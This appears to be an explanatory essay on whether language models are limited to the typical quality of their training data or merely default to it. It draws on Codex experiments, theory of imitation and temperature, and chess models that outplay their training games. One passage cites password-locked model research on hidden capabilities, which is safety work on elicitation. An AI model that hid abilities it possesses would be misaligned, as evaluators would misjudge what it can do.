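# Whether language models are limited to the typical level of their training data or only default to it

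## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it to predict a very large body of human writing, piece by piece, and it then writes by continuing whatever text a user supplies. Such a model often performs at about the typical level of its training data, meaning the quality of work most common there for the kind of task at hand. The two main explanations are a capacity limitation and a behavioural default. A model with a capacity limitation cannot exceed the typical level under any reasonable prompt, sampling method or small amount of training. A model with a behavioural default can exceed it, but produces typical work until the prompt, the sampling or some light training brings out better work. The two can look identical from outside, but a better prompt can change a default without the expense of a larger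 model, and it will not fix a capacity limitation.

The question is plainest for a base model, one trained only to predict text, before the further training (post-training) that makes it an assistant.

### A model that writes worse code than it can

OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT model on code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and called the result Codex. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes a test of whether Codex wrote the best code it could. The researchers took 30 programming problems and wrote a solution to each with one subtle bug, such as a count that is off by one. They then gave Codex 158 problems. Sometimes three correct worked examples preceded the problem, sometimes three buggy ones did, and sometimes there were no examples.

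Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after good ones, and the gap grew with model size. A comment telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. With no examples, Codex still did significantly worse than after three good ones. Someone who tested it only without examples, which is close to ordinary use, would have underestimated its ability.

The researchers concluded that Codex could write better code than it did by default. They considered whether the buggy examples made the model perform worse because they were so different from its training data, but thought this unlikely because GitHub has plenty of code with the same kinds of bugs.

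Another failure in the same work looks more like incapacity. When the researchers built task descriptions by chaining simple text operations, each added operation cut the share of correct programs by a factor of roughly two to three. The prompt contained no bad code for Codex to continue, and the instructions were plain. This is evidence for a capacity limitation but doesn't establish one, since Codex might have succeeded if the task had been posed differently.

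The evidence often fits both readings. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports that models of that time solved 41.1 to 54.9 per cent of problems on one attempt when finishing a sound partial program, and 0.5 to 3.1 per cent when the partial program contained a potential bug. The researchers suggested that the models might have defaulted to common patterns in the training data, or might have detected the bug but failed to work around it.

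### From probabilities to text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the real next tokens in the corpus as probable as possible. This objective doesn't measure whether a program runs or a statement is true. Aboulalaâ (2026) concludes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that a high probability shows that a text is typical, not that it is correct. The probabilities also depend on context. If buggy code tends to follow buggy code on GitHub, a model that fits GitHub well will predict more bugs after a bug.

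To write, the system picks one token from each set of probabilities. It can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, or it can first reshape them with a setting called temperature, $T$, which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 45, 35 and 20 per cent. At temperature one these stay the same, so the system samples from the distribution the model learned. At 0.2, the setting in the Codex test, they become about 77, 22 and 1 per cent. Near zero the leading candidate gets almost all the probability, and above one the probabilities become more even. Always taking the leading token is called greedy decoding, which experimenters commonly write as temperature zero, as in *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026). Because the Codex test used a low temperature, its samples stayed close to the model's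 first choice, so unlucky draws can explain little of the gap it measured.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, but it can miss the most probable full text. Suppose a program can begin in two ways, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. After the first beginning, ten continuations are equally likely, so each full program has probability 0.06. After the second, one continuation has probability 0.9, which gives that full program probability 0.36. Greedy decoding picks the first beginning, so it produces a program with probability 0.06.

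### What "mode" and "maximum" can mean

People often ask whether a language model is limited to the mode of its training data or can reach the maximum. "Mode" and "maximum" each have at least two meanings here.

Strictly, the mode is the most probable output in a given context. It does not directly measure quality. If 70 of 100 programmers solve a problem correctly, each in a different way, and the other 30 all copy the same faulty program, the most probable program is wrong although the typical solution is right. If the faulty programs varied and the correct ones were identical, the mode could be better than the typical solution.

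Random sampling also rarely produces the mode over a whole text. If the most probable token has probability 0.45 at every step, sampling chooses it ten times in a row about once in 2,900 tries. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of ways to generate text, notes that searches for the most probable text often end in degenerate output, a problem researchers call the inadequacy of the mode. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) adds that such output need not come from an error in the model. In its experiments on translation and story models, the most probable text among those of sufficient length was nearly always sound. A claim about "the most probable output" therefore needs to specify the context and any condition placed on the output.

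"Maximum" divides too. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, define it through the best source, the individual author or player who scores highest on average across the task. If $R$ is the average score and $f_1,\dots,f_k$ are the sources, a trained model $\hat f$ transcends its data when

$$R(\hat f)>\max_i R(f_i)$$

A more demanding standard combines the best answer anyone gave to each question. This can give a much higher score than the best single source. Suppose four specialists each answer a different quarter of a multiple-choice exam perfectly and guess among four options on the rest. Each scores about 44 per cent, but their best answers combined score 100. A model that learned from them and scores 60 per cent has beaten every one of them, yet it still misses 40 per cent of the questions, all of which at least one specialist knew how to answer. The next section covers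 the theory of whether imitation can get a model above the best source at all.

### What counts as an ability

The Codex paper counts a model as "capable" of a task if it succeeds after a change of prompt, or after fine-tuning on far less data than the original training used, provided that the method draws on what the model already contains. The paper also accepts indirect evidence, such as success on another task that requires the skill.

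*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing one. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it does so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the skill. For translating single French words, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. If such a prompt exists but the developer does not know it, the capability is hidden from them. This definition is narrower than the Codex one because it excludes capabilities that appear only after light fine-tuning. The wider Codex definition is more useful for choosing a repair, because getting a model to show a skill it already has,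 by prompt or by light training, is elicitation, while teaching it a new skill is a different and usually larger job.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, argue that, roughly, a model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions, including prompt, temperature and sampling method, in which it reliably succeeds when it tries. "Trying" presupposes no intention. An output counts as an attempt at the task if aiming at the task explains it better than aiming at something else would. Their behavioural test is whether the output responds to changes that matter to the task and stays the same under changes that do not. For example, a model instructed to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly, but it will still output 57 when 23 is changed to 24, which shows that it was not trying to add.

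Under this condition, if Codex continued faulty code with faulty code because that was the likely continuation, those outputs were not attempts at a correct program, and an evaluator should set them aside before judging its ability. An evaluator could set aside every failure this way, so Harding and Sharadin want the test for attempts fixed in advance and warn against strong claims where a model tries on only a narrow range of questions. They also admit that a model trained so thoroughly that nothing ever induces it to try might still count as able on their account. As a possible amendment, they borrow from the philosophy of action the requirement that some suitable action be practically available to the model.

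On both accounts, a model has an ability if some suitable condition exists, and lacks it if none does. One good prompt can therefore establish ability, but failed prompts don't rule it out, because an untried prompt might work. The evidence for inability is only as strong as the search for a prompt that works. Successes also need checking, because the model may have memorised the test or answered correctly by chance. Harding and Sharadin show why ability has to involve reliability with the example of a program that emits random tokens, which will produce any correct answer given enough attempts.

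### Two kinds of capacity limitation

A model may be unable to represent a skill. Aboulalaâ points out that a given network generally cannot express the true distribution of text, so training can at best reach the closest distribution the network can express. Such limits can depend on how the model is used. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, cite theoretical work showing that transformers, the standard architecture, cannot solve many sequential reasoning problems in a single pass through the network. Writing out intermediate steps gives the same model more computation, which lets it solve more problems.

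Alternatively, the model may be able to represent the skill but not have learned it, because the data held too few examples or because optimisation settled on a worse solution. More or better data can fix this without a change of architecture, but it won't help a model that is too small for the skill. Training the same architecture on data rich in the skill can help distinguish the two cases. Success shows that the architecture can learn the skill, but failure could still be due to the optimiser. The theory that Zhang and colleagues develop excludes both limits by assuming unlimited data and a learner free to choose any function. It therefore describes what imitation itself permits, and a real model may fall short of that for either reason.

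### When the test adds a difficulty of its own

A model may also score poorly because of an extra demand in the test. It has the skill being tested, and nothing in the training data pulls it towards mediocre work, but the question format also requires something it does badly. Hu and Frank (2024, *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*) took this idea from developmental psychology, where a child may fail a task because of how the experimenter asks.

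They tested 13 open base models of the time, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, in four domains. To test grammar, they showed a model two sentences and asked it to answer "1" or "2" to pick the better one. They also checked, without asking, which sentence the model gave a higher probability. This second method usually gave higher scores. They compared the same two methods for word prediction. For two kinds of reasoning, they compared having the model write an answer with having it choose between fixed options.

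The gap between the demanding and the undemanding format shrank as models grew, and the effect was statistically significant in three domains. The exception was reflective reasoning, which uses puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. There, the larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer. One model family, Pythia, showed little change with size. A separate comparison of checkpoints from a single model's training found that ability appeared earlier in the undemanding format. The particular models tested are now dated, but the trend suggests that answer format alone should affect much larger models less. It also means that failures are most likely to mislead readers about a model's ability when the model is weak.

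Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers apply this caution unevenly, readily doubting that a good score proves competence but seldom doubting that a bad one proves its absence. They add two causes of misleading failure besides awkward formats: too little computation at the time of answering, and interference inside the network. For example, small transformers trained on modular arithmetic can already have formed a general solution while memorised answers still interfere with their performance.

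It is hard to decide which of a test's demands are extra. When models did badly on letter analogies in a scrambled alphabet, some researchers inferred that they lacked general analogical ability. Others replied that the scrambled version required counting, which the models did poorly. Millière and Rathkopf would call a demand extra if the failure comes from parts of the system that play no role in its successes. This criterion is reasonable but hard to apply without looking inside the network. Without such evidence, almost any failure could be blamed on the test.

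The buggy-completion result is ambiguous in this way. The models solved 3.9 to 9.3 per cent of those problems when they received no partial program, and fewer when they received a buggy one. Writing a correct program around someone else's error is an extra task, so the low score reflects both how well the models handle that task and what they would have written by default.

### A scale for locating a failure

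Since ability depends on what an evaluator is willing to change, it helps to ask how large a change success requires.

| The model succeeds | What the evaluator changes | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| By default | Nothing | It exhibits the ability |
| Under another context | Instructions, examples, labels or answer format, with the weights fixed | Behavioural default, or an extra demand of the test |
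| With more samples | The number of attempts, sometimes with a different temperature | The ability is present but unreliable, if the number of attempts is modest |
| After light training | The weights, using far less data than the original training | Behavioural default that prompting did not shift |
| Only after substantial new learning | The weights, using a large amount of new training | Capacity limitation |

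Codex belongs in the second row because three good examples improved its code without changing its weights. The boundary between the last two rows is a matter of degree. Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as strictly a new model, but they count success after fine-tuning with very little compute as indirect evidence that the old model already had the ability. They propose measuring how hard the ability was to elicit by the amount of compute required. Greenblatt and colleagues likewise don't count very large fine-tuning runs, which can teach new capabilities, as elicitation. Neither group says how much compute marks the point where elicitation becomes teaching.

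## What the theory of imitation predicts

Theory supports a narrow version of the common view that a base model, because it is trained only to predict what people wrote, can be no better than those people. Whether the limit applies depends on how a user samples from the model and on which authors wrote about which subjects.

### Whether human text sets a human ceiling

The argument for a ceiling is that humans wrote the training text, so a perfect copy of those humans would predict it as well as anything could. Training therefore does not favour any ability that humans lack, and a model can be no more capable than the smartest author in the data.

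Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, replied in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The author only had to multiply two primes, but a model reading from left to right sees the product first and has to factorise it, which is far harder for large numbers. Yudkowsky does not expect language models to manage this, but more ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. Predicting the results section of a scientific paper well, for example, takes some understanding of what caused the results. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026), a newsletter essay, gives the example of doctors writing case histories of a disease they don't understand. The doctors only note that a farmer with a cough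 later developed a fever, but a model that predicts the fever reliably needs something like a theory of the disease.

People also post text that machines produced. For example, the training data may include games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human. A model that predicted those games perfectly would have to find Stockfish's moves, regardless of how well the people who posted the games play chess.

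Critics in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay objected that the best possible score on a task is a poor guide to how close a particular network will get to it, which depends on the network's design and computing limits. Defenders answered that Yudkowsky claimed only that text prediction keeps rewarding improvement past the human level. That claim is enough to defeat the argument for a ceiling, but it doesn't show that any model has exceeded the human level. Another commenter called the question academic by 2024, because developers were by then also using synthetic data and human feedback. The question still bears on what a base model can do before that later training.

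Yudkowsky also distinguishes making an error from predicting one. An actress can guess which mistakes a person will make and act them out without being prone to them herself. Similarly, a model might have enough information to answer correctly and still write a mistake because it is the likely continuation. Prediction alone would then make the model default to the typical level of its training data.

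Whether a real model would learn the expert's skill is less clear. Training reduces the average error over all text, and a rare skill may have almost no effect on that average. If one token in 100,000 depends on expert skill, and having the skill would double the probability the model assigns to each such token, then learning it lowers the average loss by 0.00001 bits per token. A model could reach a low loss through grammar and common facts without learning the skill.

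Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, a working paper, makes a version of this counter-reply precise. He ranks patterns of dependence between tokens by their strength $\sigma_k$ across the mix of training tasks, and assumes that strength falls as $k^{-\nu}$. Representing a pattern costs the inverse of its strength, and a model with $N$ parameters has a limited budget, so it can represent only the strongest $M$ patterns:

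$$\sum_{k=1}^{M}\sigma_k^{-1}\le \kappa N^{1/d}$$

Here $\kappa$ and $d$ depend on the architecture. With $\nu=2$ and $d=1$, doubling the number of patterns takes about eight times the parameters. Models also learn patterns in a similar order as data grows, and doubling the number learned takes about four times the data. If expert skill relies on weak patterns, a model learns it late or not at all. Majumdar assumes the rule relating patterns to parameters by analogy with a simpler statistical method, so the result spells out the counter-reply but does not confirm it.

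The two positions are compatible because the training objective can reward expert skill that a given model has not acquired. Only experiments can show which models have acquired it.

### Why faithful imitation gives the average score

In the setting of Zhang and colleagues, there are $k$ sources, and for each prompt $x$ one of them, chosen with equal probability, supplies the answer $y$. The answers in the data then follow the average of the sources' distributions:

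$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x)$$

Prediction loss is lowest when the model's distribution equals that of the data. With unlimited data and a free choice of function, the trained model $\hat f$ is therefore exactly $\bar f$. The average score $R$ is an expected reward, and the expectation of an average is the average of the expectations, so

$$R(\hat f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\le \max_i R(f_i)$$

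A perfect imitator's average score is the average of its sources' scores, which cannot exceed the highest of them. If two equally represented sources score 40 and 80, the imitator scores 60. A model sampled at temperature one therefore cannot outperform its best source in this setting, however capable it is.

The theory predicts that even a model that has perfectly learned both sources' skills would score 60 when sampled faithfully, at temperature one. Middling output at that temperature is therefore not evidence of a capacity limitation.

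### How a low temperature acts as a vote

Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling at a low temperature beats the best source exactly when always giving the most probable answer does. As the temperature falls to zero, the expected reward approaches the reward for always giving the most probable answer. If that limit is higher than the best source's reward, so is the expected reward at every sufficiently low temperature. Their temperature formula differs slightly from the usual one, but both have the same limit.

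Choosing the most probable answer under $\bar f$ amounts to holding a vote in which each source splits one ballot among the answers it might give. This vote can pick the correct answer even if every source is usually wrong. Suppose two sources each give the correct answer 40 per cent of the time, but otherwise one gives answer A and the other gives answer B. Each source's most probable answer is wrong, but in their average the correct answer has 40 per cent and A and B have 30 per cent each, so a model at a temperature near zero is almost always right.

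A model trained on a single source can be more accurate than that source. If someone answers correctly half the time and picks at random among ten options the other half, a model that imitates them exactly gives the correct answer a probability of 55 per cent and each wrong answer 5 per cent. The model's most probable answer is then always correct, although the source is right only 55 per cent of the time.

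Voting also combines the knowledge of specialists, such as the four in the previous section who each knew a different quarter of an exam and guessed at the rest. On every question, one specialist always picks the correct answer and the other three each pick it a quarter of the time, so it averages about 44 per cent of the vote. Each wrong answer averages about 19 per cent. A model that learned this distribution scores 44 per cent at temperature one, the same as each specialist, and 100 per cent near temperature zero.

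These results treat an answer as a single choice. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable full text, so the vote describes a chess move or a short factual answer better than it describes an essay. Voting fails if the voters make the same mistake, and even when it works, it only removes errors. Zhang and colleagues state that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

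### Three ways to exceed the best source

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this removal of errors skill denoising. It applies when all the sources answer the same kinds of question and their errors are independent. The paper adds skill selection and skill generalization, each of which comes from dropping one of the original assumptions.

Selection drops the assumption that every source is equally likely to answer every question. Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do. If $g(i\mid x)$ is the probability that an answer to prompt $x$ comes from source $i$, the perfect imitator becomes

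$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} g(i\mid x)\,f_i(y\mid x)$$

Faithful sampling can beat the best source when sources write mostly in the fields they know best. Suppose a lawyer scores 90 on law and 30 on cryptography, a cryptographer does the reverse, and the test covers both fields equally. Each averages 60. If each wrote 80 per cent of the text in their own field, the imitator scores $0.8\times 90+0.2\times 30=78$ at temperature one. If they had written equally often in both fields, it would score 60.

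For two sources $a$ and $b$, with $r_x(f)$ the expected reward of $f$ on prompt $x$, Abreu and colleagues derive a condition that any such success must meet. The imitator has to beat $a$, which requires

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[g(b\mid x)\,(r_x(f_b)-r_x(f_a))\big]>0$$

and it has to beat $b$, which requires the same with the letters exchanged. Adding the two gives their Theorem 2.1:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0$$

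In words, each source must tend to write more where it is better. This condition is necessary but not sufficient for the imitator to beat its best source. If $a$ scores 90 on everything, $b$ scores 50, and $a$ writes 80 per cent of the text, the condition holds, but the imitator scores only 82.

Whether people write most about what they know varies by subject. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, expects the pattern to fail for conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience, where the people who write most may be the least accurate. On such subjects a faithful imitator could do worse than the average person, because its default level depends on the people who write about the subject, whose accuracy can differ from that of the whole population.

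Generalization drops the assumption that the test questions resemble ones in the data. One source knows who wrote a book and another knows where that author was born, but nobody has answered the question of where the book's author was born. A model can answer by chaining the two facts:

$$f^*(a,r_1,r_2)=g^*(g^*(a,r_1),r_2)$$

Here $g^*$ looks up one fact, $a$ is the book, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the relations "author of" and "birthplace of". The prediction objective doesn't guarantee that the model learns this function. Abreu and colleagues argue that it will if training favours simple solutions and the data contains so many chained facts that memorising them separately is more complicated than learning to chain. They support this with an intuitive argument and an experiment on invented facts, which the next section covers. They also note that if the model writes down the author's name before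 answering, the problem becomes one of selection, because each step is a fact that some source knows.

Cunningham lists similar mechanisms under the names noise, specialization and interpolation, and adds two more. A model may have better prior assumptions than people do, or it may extract tacit knowledge, which people use to make judgements but cannot state. He thinks that noise reduction and specialization are enough to beat the best individual, but that beating the best answer anyone gave to each question requires interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge.

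Cunningham's example of better priors also illustrates a behavioural default. Suppose a model trained on astronomical records has learned a cycle that no astronomer has noticed. If asked where Venus will be on a given date, it should answer as an astronomer would. If given the opening words of an observation log for that date, it should give the position that the cycle implies. The model would show its better ability only when prompted for a measurement instead of an opinion. Cunningham knew of no clear real case of a language model beating people through better priors.

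### A mixture of novices and experts

Grouping authors by skill makes the effect of context easier to see. *Skill* here is a hidden variable $s$, and the model's distribution over answers is

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_s p(s\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,s)$$

The first factor is the probability that an author of skill $s$ wrote this kind of text, and the second is how such an author answers. The formula has the same form as Abreu and colleagues' mixture. Skill is one circumstance outside the text that affects what people write, and *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?* (2026) argues more broadly that writing depends on such circumstances, including people's goals and beliefs.

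Suppose novices write 70 per cent of the answers to a question and are right 30 per cent of the time, while experts write 30 per cent and are right 90 per cent of the time. A model that has learned both groups perfectly is right with probability

$$0.7\times 0.3+0.3\times 0.9=0.48$$

when sampled at temperature one. What it does near temperature zero depends on how the novices go wrong. Their errors make up 49 per cent of all answers. Spread over ten different wrong answers, that is about 5 per cent each, so the correct answer is the mode by a wide margin. If the novices share one misconception, the wrong answer has 49 per cent against 48 for the correct one. The mode is now wrong, and lowering the temperature takes the model from being right about half the time to being always wrong.

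Adding a context more typical of experts might raise the expert share to 60 per cent. The correct answer then has probability $0.4\times 0.3+0.6\times 0.9=0.66$ and the shared error falls to 28 per cent, so the mode is correct again, although the model's weights have not changed.

| Situation | Expert share | Sampled answers that are correct | Most common wrong answer | Most probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
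| Novices make ten different errors | 30% | 48% | about 5% | Correct |
| Novices share one error | 30% | 48% | 49% | Wrong |
| Shared error, context typical of experts | 60% | 66% | 28% | Correct |
| Shared error, expert component never learned | No effect | 30% | 70% | Wrong |

The last row shows the capacity limitation. A model that learned only how novices answer stays at 30 per cent in every context, because it has no expert component for a context to elicit.

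A small change of context can have a large effect when the two most likely answers are nearly tied. With the shared error, the correct answer becomes the most likely once the expert share passes about 31 per cent, assuming the experts' own mistakes fall elsewhere. A feature of the prompt raises the share from 30 to 31 per cent, by Bayes' rule, if it is about 5 per cent more common in expert text than in novice text. Raising the share to 60 per cent takes a feature that is 3.5 times as common. A prompt that merely mentions expertise might therefore do little, since novices can claim to be experts too. The buggy examples in the Codex test may have shifted the mixture towards careless authors. That would fit the finding that the gap grew with model size, if larger models are better at inferring the kind of author from the context.

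Suppose 30 per cent of novices answer a question correctly and the rest split evenly among ten wrong answers. A model trained only on novices can then beat the typical novice without any expert skill, because near temperature zero it picks the most common answer, which is the correct one. A gain from lower temperature therefore doesn't show that a model has learned how experts answer. A gain from context on questions where novices share an error is better evidence.

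### Whether ambiguity in the prompt sets a ceiling

Majumdar's working paper also claims that every generative task has a reliability ceiling that no model can exceed at any scale. If this ceiling held for correctness, it would be a capacity limitation that no prompt for the same task could remove without adding information. He defines it as

$$R^*=\frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}=1-\frac{H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

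where $X$ is the prompt and $Y$ is the reference output, the text that the model should reproduce. The entropy $H(Y)$ measures the uncertainty about that text before seeing the prompt, and $H(Y\mid X)$ measures what uncertainty remains afterwards. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the difference between them. The proof rests on a standard result, the data processing inequality, according to which computing something from the prompt cannot add information about $Y$ that the prompt lacks.

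The ceiling applies to greedy decoding and voting over many samples as well as to faithful sampling, because all three compute their output from the prompt. But it limits how much an output reveals about the reference text, which is different from how often the output is correct.

The novices and experts show that a model can have perfect accuracy even when the ceiling is low. Suppose there are many questions, each with eleven possible answers that are equally likely to be correct. Authors are right 48 per cent of the time, and their errors spread evenly over the ten wrong answers. Then $H(Y)$ is about 3.46 bits, $H(Y\mid X)$ is about 2.73, and the ceiling is 0.21. Greedy decoding still answers every question correctly. It also reaches the ceiling, because the correct answer contains all the information the question gives about what a randomly chosen author wrote. The ceiling is low because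 a particular author's answer is hard to guess.

Majumdar avoids this problem for tasks with checkable answers. Many different programs can meet a specification, so he counts all programs that pass the tests as equivalent, which raises the ceiling to one. The theorem then gives no reason to expect typical work on such tasks. For other tasks, he divides the gap between the ceiling and one into a part that more context could close, by supplying a missing fact or an unstated preference, and a subjective part that no context can close. In the example, a context that raises the expert share to 60 per cent lifts the ceiling to about 0.41. A checker outside the model can also help by picking out a correct answer from several attempts. If each independent attempt has a 48 per cent chance of success, five attempts include at least one correct answer 96 per cent of the time.

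Majumdar compares benchmarks as evidence for different ceilings. The leading models' scores cluster near the maximum on several mathematics benchmarks and well below it on most writing benchmarks. He takes the lower clustering as a sign of subjective context, but it could also arise if the models share a default or if graders rarely award top marks.

The paper's argument that long outputs lower the ceiling further also needs a correction. The proposition assumes that the chance of an error at each token is *at most* $\epsilon$, and concludes that an output of $L$ tokens goes wrong with probability at least $1-e^{-\epsilon L}$. This doesn't follow, because a model that never erred would satisfy the assumption but violate the conclusion. The assumption should be that the chance of an error at each token is *at least* $\epsilon$.

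### What each explanation predicts

The mixture model predicts different results for a language model that has learned the expert component and one that has not. Each test of these predictions can fail in a different way, so agreement between several tests is stronger evidence than a large effect in one.

| Test | Behavioural default | Capacity limitation | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Context typical of expert work raises quality above the typical level, most clearly where novices share an error | No context raises quality above the typical level, though a bad one may lower it | The prompt may supply the missing skill, or nobody has tried the right prompt |
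| Sampling | Low temperature helps if the correct answer leads and hurts if a shared error leads; a modest number of attempts includes expert answers | Neither a lower temperature nor a modest number of attempts gets past the typical level | Voting removes scattered errors without expert skill, and repeated guessing finds some correct answers by luck |
| Internal measurement | Information about the correct answer, or about the author's skill, is present even when the output is typical | Where the output fails, the information is missing too | The measuring tool may learn the task itself, or the information may be present but have no influence on the output |
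| Light training | A few good examples bring a large gain that carries over to problems unlike them | The gain is small or stays close to the examples, and more requires substantial new training | The training may teach the skill instead of eliciting it, or use too few examples to shift a strong default |

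## Models trained from scratch on data of known skill

Testing whether a model can beat its best source requires knowing how good that source is. Nobody knows this for a commercial language model, whose training text comes from millions of unidentified authors. One solution is to train a new model only on data from people, or simulated people, whose skill stays below a known cap, and then test whether the model scores above the cap. Other tests of the two explanations lack this reference point.

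### Chess models that outplayed their data

Zhang and colleagues ran this test on chess, using games from the website Lichess, where each player has a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) equates a gap of 200 points to a win rate of roughly 75 per cent for the stronger player. Zhang and colleagues selected three datasets from about a billion games played in 2023, capping players' ratings at 1000, 1300 and 1500, and trained a model called ChessFormer on each. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the written record of a game one character at a time. The records included the moves and the result, but not the players' ratings, the rules or the board.

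To rate a model, the researchers had it play 100 games against Stockfish at each of three strength settings, which they had estimated to have Lichess ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500, but the model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. The gains appeared only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts when all the sources face the same positions. A closer analysis puts the model capped at 1000 nearer 1450, which is 450 points above the highest rating in its data. Under the standard Elo formula, it would score about 93 per cent against a player at the cap. The estimates of Stockfish's ratings are uncertain by only 45 to 59 points. Because ratings are estimates, some players below the cap were probably stronger than their ratings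 suggest, but this is unlikely to explain a 450-point difference.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reported a mean Lichess rating of 1525 at the time of the study. A low temperature therefore raised a model trained on weak players' games only to about the average level on the site.

To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the model capped at 1000 had played at temperature 0.001 against the weakest Stockfish setting. At each of the model's moves, about 38 per game, they also sampled 100 alternatives at temperature 1. Stockfish then estimated the chance of winning after each move.

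| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Move is Stockfish's first choice | Move is in Stockfish's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.80% | 22.61% | 44.00% |
| 0.75 | 38.79% | 25.08% | 47.84% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.61% | 54.26% |

The average gain of 2.15 percentage points per move came mostly from a small share of positions. Lowering the temperature made little difference in most positions, but in some it raised the chance of winning by more than five points. The researchers think this is because weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, and the vote removes blunders that differ from player to player.

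This vote cannot be literal for most of a game, because almost every position after about move 15 is unique. The model has to generalise from similar positions. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's internal representations group positions partly by which side is winning. This makes such generalisation plausible but does not show that generalisation produced the gain.

They also found that existing language models, with 163 million to 7 billion parameters, scored higher on questions about Wikipedia passages at a lower temperature. A low temperature therefore also helps with ordinary text, but this does not test transcendence, because nobody knows how well the best author in those models' training data would have answered.

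### Why the third model did not exceed its cap

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the games of players rated up to 1500 were not varied enough. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble an error-prone player rated 2000.

They tested this by measuring how much players disagreed. From a million games in each dataset, they took the positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which gave about 2,700 to 3,200 positions per dataset. For each position $x$ they computed a normalised entropy,

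$$\mathcal{H}(x)=\frac{-\sum_y f(y\mid x)\log_2 f(y\mid x)}{\log_2 n_x}$$

where $f(y\mid x)$ is the share of players who chose move $y$ and $n_x$ is the number of legal moves. The value is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if the players spread evenly over all legal moves. Average entropy was highest in the data capped at 1000, lower at 1300 and lowest at 1500.

The order fits the explanation, but the measure is indirect. Positions that recur often enough to count come from the opening, the start of the middlegame and the endgame, so the measure misses most of the middlegame, where many decisive blunders may occur. Entropy also falls whether players agree on a good move or a bad one, so it does not isolate the shared errors that voting cannot remove.

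A limit of the model could equally explain the failure. Two models whose training data differed by 300 points reached about the same level, as one would expect if something other than the data limited them. All three models were the same size and, according to the published settings, trained for the same number of steps. They also had to work out the board position from a list of moves, and a model that loses track of the pieces will lose games however good its training data is.

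Two experiments that Zhang and colleagues don't report would help separate the explanations. The first would train a larger model on the data capped at 1500. If it played well above 1500, the small model's size was the obstacle. The second would train the same small model on games by much stronger players. If it still played at about 1500, the data was probably not what limited it.

The paper also reports a toy experiment in which model size could not be the limit. Five simulated labellers sorted points into ten classes, each using a slightly wrong version of the correct rule, and the learner was a simple model that could represent the correct rule exactly. It beat the best labeller when the labellers disagreed enough and the temperature was low. Too little disagreement can therefore keep a learner from surpassing its best labeller even when it has enough capacity, but the experiment doesn't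 show whether the chess model was held back by too little disagreement or too little capacity.

### Whether the Maia models outplay their data

Maia, an older family of chess models, offers a second test. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg describe nine networks, each trained on 12 million Lichess games between players within one 100-point rating range, from 1100 to 1900. A Maia model always plays the move it rates most probable and does not search ahead. This is equivalent to a temperature of zero, so the theory predicts that it should outplay the players it was trained on if their errors are scattered.

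Maia's makers, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, state in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each Maia plays above the rating range it learned from. They compare playing the 1100 model to facing a committee of players rated 1100, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. The project's code page, CSSLab's *maia-chess*, repeats the claim, but neither source gives a measurement.

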